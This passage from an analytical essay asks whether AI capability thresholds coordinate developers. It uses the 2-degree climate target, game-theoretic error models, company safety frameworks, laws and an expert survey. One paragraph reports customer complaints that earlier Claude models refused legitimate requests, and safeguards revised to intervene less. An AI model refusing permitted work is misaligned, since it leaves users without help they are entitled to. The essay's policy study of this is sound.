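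The target clearly gave governments and researchers a focal point for discussion. Knutti and colleagues found it useful for "anchoring discussions" but ineffective at bringing about the necessary emissions cuts. Almost every government had endorsed it, yet at the time of their paper the world was still heading for 3 to 5 degrees of warming by 2100. That is a poor record, though it doesn't prove that the target had no effect, because nobody can know what emissions would have been without it.

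Part of the explanation is that global temperature depends on everyone's emissions, so no single country can cross the 2-degree line. To turn the target into duties, governments would have to divide up the remaining emissions, and they disagree about how to share the burden. A capability threshold is better in this respect, because each developer's model is either past it or not. It also marks when a duty begins, while the 2-degree target sets a goal for the world. Knutti and colleagues thought that governments most needed to agree on how to start.

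The 2-degree climate target also shows that a simple number can be vague. "Pre-industrial" could mean 1750, before reliable global temperature records, or the second half of the nineteenth century, and the choice affects how much past pollution counts against each country. Governments have not made clear whether warming may temporarily exceed 2 degrees. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for keeping warming "well below" 2 degrees, and CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, notes that such ambiguity is convenient for politicians who might not keep their promises. A vague capability threshold could be convenient for AI developers for the same reason.

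Parties can also disagree about which focal point to use. By 2015 more than 100 countries supported a limit of 1.5 degrees instead. Knutti and colleagues thought this dispute mattered little at the time because both limits required similar immediate action. Rival capability thresholds would matter more if a model fell between them, because one developer would then have to apply a safeguard that another would not.

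David Victor and Charles Kennel went further, arguing in 2014 that governments should drop the 2-degree target. In a passage quoted by National Geographic, they accepted that it had offered "a simple focal point," but they saw little science behind it. In a reply to critics, *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), they wrote that policy coordination needs indicators "rooted in what real firms and governments can actually deliver." Capability thresholds meet this standard only in part, because a company controls which models it trains and what safeguards it applies but often can't tell how capable a model is.

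### When each developer measures its own distance from the line

Developers mostly test their own models, often with their own methods. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the threshold is 10 percent and tests are accurate only to within three percentage points. Suppose also that five developers separately test equally capable models, and that each test's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

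| True chance of success | Chance that one developer's test shows at least 10% | Chance that all five tests do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3% |
| 11% | 67% | 13% |
| 12% | 83% | 40% |
| 13% | 100% | 100% |

Although all five developers are honest and accept the same line, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one of them goes without the safeguard when the true figure is 12 percent. That developer looks like a cheat to its rivals. A developer that really is cheating can also report 9 percent and have it taken for an honest mistake.

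Errors like these can destroy an agreement that relies on retaliation. Suppose that in the repeated game, each honest developer has a 5 percent chance per round of wrongly appearing to have broken the agreement. The chance of a round with no false alarm is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the first false alarm comes after four or five rounds on average. Developers then have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, and the lowest δ that sustains the agreement rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. With a 10 percent chance of error, it rises to about 0.85. At 13 percent, the chance of a round with no false alarm falls below half, and no suspension of cooperation would be long enough to deter cheating, even if the developers caught every real cheat.

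A safety buffer helps, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. If every developer adopts the safeguard when its test shows 7 percent, all five will have it by the time the true figure reaches 10. They may still disagree, but now when the true figure is between 4 and 10 instead of between 7 and 13, so less harm is at stake. It also means that developers should be slower to retaliate when a rival appears to be only just over the line.

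Having one outside body test every model in the same way would help more. The tests could still be wrong, but they would tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose they underestimate every model by two percentage points. All five developers would then adopt the safeguard when the true figure was 12 percent instead of 10, and none of them would appear to be cheating. Such a short delay does fairly little damage if harm rises smoothly, but it could be disastrous if harm jumped at 10 percent.

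Smooth harm therefore makes a shared line more forgiving, provided the developers also measure capabilities the same way. They would have to agree on a tester, give it equal access to their models and avoid training specifically for its tests. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether some capabilities were over the line. An outside judge as uncertain as METR was about the speed of Anthropic's research could settle disputes about who had crossed it, but couldn't be confident that its decisions were correct.

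## What company thresholds have coordinated since 2023

Capability thresholds have worked best inside companies, where managers can enforce them. They have also led rivals to write similar policies and lawmakers to require them. But neither the policies nor the main laws require different companies to act at the same capability level.

### Inside Anthropic

The best-documented case is Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard. To meet it, the company built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

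Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decided which customers could have exemptions, and worked with partners that offer Claude on their own platforms so that those platforms ran the same classifiers. These people had different managers and their own views about what was dangerous, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with their departments to coordinate the work.

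Anthropic also wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it thought it met the standard. When someone later suggested changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

These teams shared a boss who could settle disputes, which rival companies lack. Even so, the filters missed contractors' conversations for nearly a year.

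The same standard worked less well for security. It concentrated effort on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data could leave the company's systems, and Karnofsky worries that this led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements. He is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received. A threshold can coordinate people's work without ensuring that they work on what is most useful. Most of this evidence comes from one insider who helped run the policy, though he criticises it freely.

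### Similar policies, different lines

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top," and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks soon afterwards. METR deserves some of the credit, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies.

In 2025 METR reviewed twelve companies' policies. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. But when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies, at least six other signatories of the Seoul pledge, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

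Companies have also responded alike to at least one danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This is the best evidence that similar thresholds produce similar behaviour, though companies with similar models and worries might have done the same without the thresholds.

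On cyberattacks, the policies differ much more. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording in three companies' policies, using versions that predate Google's 2026 revision.

| Policy | Cyber threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None; an earlier version described the danger but left the threshold undecided | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
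| OpenAI "High," April 2025 | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Ability |
| OpenAI "Critical," April 2025 | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Ability |

Google's threshold and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same danger, so the two companies could probably agree on a common version. But under the current wording, a model could meet one threshold and not the other. Suppose a model automates attacks that criminals already carry out just as well with older software. It might meet OpenAI's threshold because of what it can do, but not Google's, because it adds little harm.

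In the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "Critical" level had no equivalent at the other two companies. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. Under those policies, neither of the other two companies would have had a matching threshold to apply to an equally capable model.

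Anthropic, by contrast, released models that week whose safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For some users, cybersecurity interventions would fall by roughly 60 percent per session. Customers had complained that the earlier models refused legitimate requests, so the new safeguards may simply have been more precise. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the two companies were applying similar standards.

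Numbers would make the policies easier to compare, but few companies give any. In the 2025 scoring, eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less for quantified thresholds. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful." OpenAI's threshold for AI research was an exception. No company scored above 10 percent on setting measurable standards for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

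Some revisions made comparison harder. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none. It also replaced an example of doubled research progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates." xAI's final framework, released in August 2025, dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

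The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. Still, a company that wants to know whether a rival has kept its promise has to start with the wording.

Security is easier to compare because there is a common scale, RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry both refer to it. Companies have no shared scale for how dangerous a model is.

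### Promises that depend on rivals

A company may be reluctant to adopt a safeguard if its rivals don't, so several policies include promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has three such promises. The first two concern "highly capable" models, a term meant to match the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
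|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon match it | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if needed |
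| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November, so the first two promises could soon matter. The promise about being in the lead will rarely apply if, as Amodei says, leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The promise to match competitors requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had four rivals and each independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be 41 percent. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

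The promise to match has a further problem if every company adopts it. Suppose five companies each agree to use strong safeguards once the other four do. All five could keep their word forever without adding any safeguards. To avoid this, at least one has to go first, or they need to agree on a date.

A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to loosen its safeguards. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports a further condition that overall risk must not increase. The clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk," which means the risk that one more model adds to existing risk.

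Marginal risk can understate the harm that models cause together. Suppose one unguarded model causes $100 million of harm a year, and two similar ones from different companies cause $110 million, because most criminals need only one. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds just $10 million, since criminals could do most of the damage with the other. But if only one company added safeguards, $100 million of harm a year would remain.

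OpenAI's condition would prevent this if read strictly, because the second model still adds $10 million. But a company could read it loosely and treat such a small addition as no increase.

Unlike the previous version, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model might not count if any company had already released one with the same ability.

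Conditional promises can support cooperation. In the repeated game, each developer keeps the agreement because the others will respond if it doesn't. But this works only if developers can see what the others are doing and the response leaves the cheater worse off. A company that quietly lowers its safeguards to match a careless rival may not hurt the rival.

### What the law requires

Governments have adopted the companies' frameworks more readily than their thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to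 publish a framework.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a definition of the harm they are meant to prevent. Anterola and colleagues summarise a catastrophic risk under these laws as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This gives companies a common measure of harm, but each still has to decide which capabilities could cause that much. The European code calls for more detail, including measurable thresholds, but companies still choose their own.

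Fining companies for breaking their own rules may also encourage vague rules. Regulators can more easily prove that a company broke a promise to act when a model passes a particular test than a promise to act on "meaningful uplift." But the fine is tiny compared with Anthropic's value, so bad publicity would probably worry the company more.

Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework for complying with the Californian and European rules. It still bases its approach on its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Some voluntary thresholds may therefore not be enforceable, depending on how regulators read the law.

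Amodei's proposal would go much further by letting agencies block models that reach certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. It would require action, and a single agency could apply the same threshold to every company.

### What experts wanted

Many experts had asked for more than this. In autumn 2024, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* had 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

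| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

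Today's thresholds fall well short of what the experts wanted, since companies mostly write their own and outsiders struggle to verify them. The experts were less sure what should happen at a threshold, agreeing fairly strongly that reaching one should lead to more safeguards (1.21) but only mildly that it should help decide whether to pause development (0.50).

People in the private sector were also less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. They rated the idea 0.50 on average, compared with 1.33 among everyone else.

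The survey covered what thresholds should be like, not whether they were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them. It also came before most of the experience described here. Agreement that thresholds should be harmonised isn't evidence that harmonising them would work.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, makes a more modest case. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that setting thresholds in advance makes decisions less ad hoc and gives developers and regulators time to prepare. It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because they are more closely tied to real danger than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. But it does not propose a common threshold, and it lists how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

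### Why Anthropic's thresholds did not create consensus

Besides inspiring similar policies, Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, it concluded that this "did not play out in practice," although the thresholds had some effect.

The company gave three causes. Its evidence was too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for higher levels were too hard to adopt alone.

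Ambiguity mattered for biological weapons, where Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed the threshold. Cybersecurity, where the evidence is clearer, offers a rough test of how much it mattered. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for "collective action" to strengthen defences. Clearer evidence may therefore help companies agree that a danger is real, but it had not yet led them to agree on when their own models need stronger safeguards.

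Politics explains less than Anthropic suggests. The company pointed out that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the US federal level. But California, New York and the European Union all adopted rules in this period. Those rules mostly require companies to publish plans, which is a light burden. The political climate seems to have limited how much governments demanded more than whether they acted.

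Cost is the explanation that best fits which safeguards companies have adopted. Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards on its own, and some other companies adopted similar weapons classifiers even though the evidence was ambiguous. Security against the most capable states is far more expensive, and no threshold has yet led to it. Karnofsky has also found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safeguard would slow companies down, and are more willing to require what developers already do.

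The causes also reinforce each other. People accept an easy precaution on weak evidence but want much stronger evidence for a burdensome one, which politicians struggle to defend when the evidence is ambiguous. Clearer tests alone would probably not be enough to get the most burdensome safeguards adopted.

Anthropic published this assessment along with a policy that dropped its promise to pause, so it had a reason to stress causes beyond its control. Its admission that its thresholds were unclear is more convincing, because it reflects badly on how the company designed them.

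### Would companies have done this anyway?

Nobody has observed the same companies without thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much the thresholds achieved. Companies might have built weapons classifiers because they feared lawsuits, bad publicity or regulation, or because their staff were worried. Cautious companies are also more likely to write safety policies, which would make the policies look effective even if they changed nothing.

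The available comparisons are weak. The nine companies whose policies had capability thresholds differ from the three that had none in the models they build and the pressures they face. Comparing Anthropic before and after it dropped its promise to pause has a similar problem. It delayed training a new model in November 2026, but by then its models were also much more capable and the dangers more obvious.

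A better test would compare companies on one safeguard at a time. If companies with a threshold for biological weapons adopted classifiers sooner than equally advanced companies without such a threshold, that would be stronger evidence that the threshold led to the safeguard. Even that evidence would be weak, because there are so few leading developers to compare.

### Cryptography without a preset level

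In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded together to a danger without citing any capability threshold. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then jointly backed the government's call to upgrade.

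On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their systems to newer, unaffected methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

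Several things made this easier than agreeing about biological weapons. Researchers can check a mathematical weakness directly, without estimating what a novice might do with a model's help. Both companies had found problems, so neither had to take the other's word that the danger was real. Replacement standards already existed, and the government could tell everyone to adopt them. Keeping the findings secret was also probably a much smaller sacrifice for the companies than pausing development would have been.

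A specific discovery can therefore prompt joint action without an agreed capability level. But thresholds may have helped indirectly. The companies found the weaknesses because they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and their safety policies may have made such testing more routine, though the statement doesn't show whether they did.

The companies had other reasons to act together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government coordinated to calm fears after conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. A joint statement would have helped with that even if the two companies' safeguards were quite different.

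Outsiders can check little in the statement because it doesn't specify how strong the new safeguards must be, whether the companies' safeguards will match, or what would happen if one company weakened its own. The companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and the statement doesn't bind anyone else.
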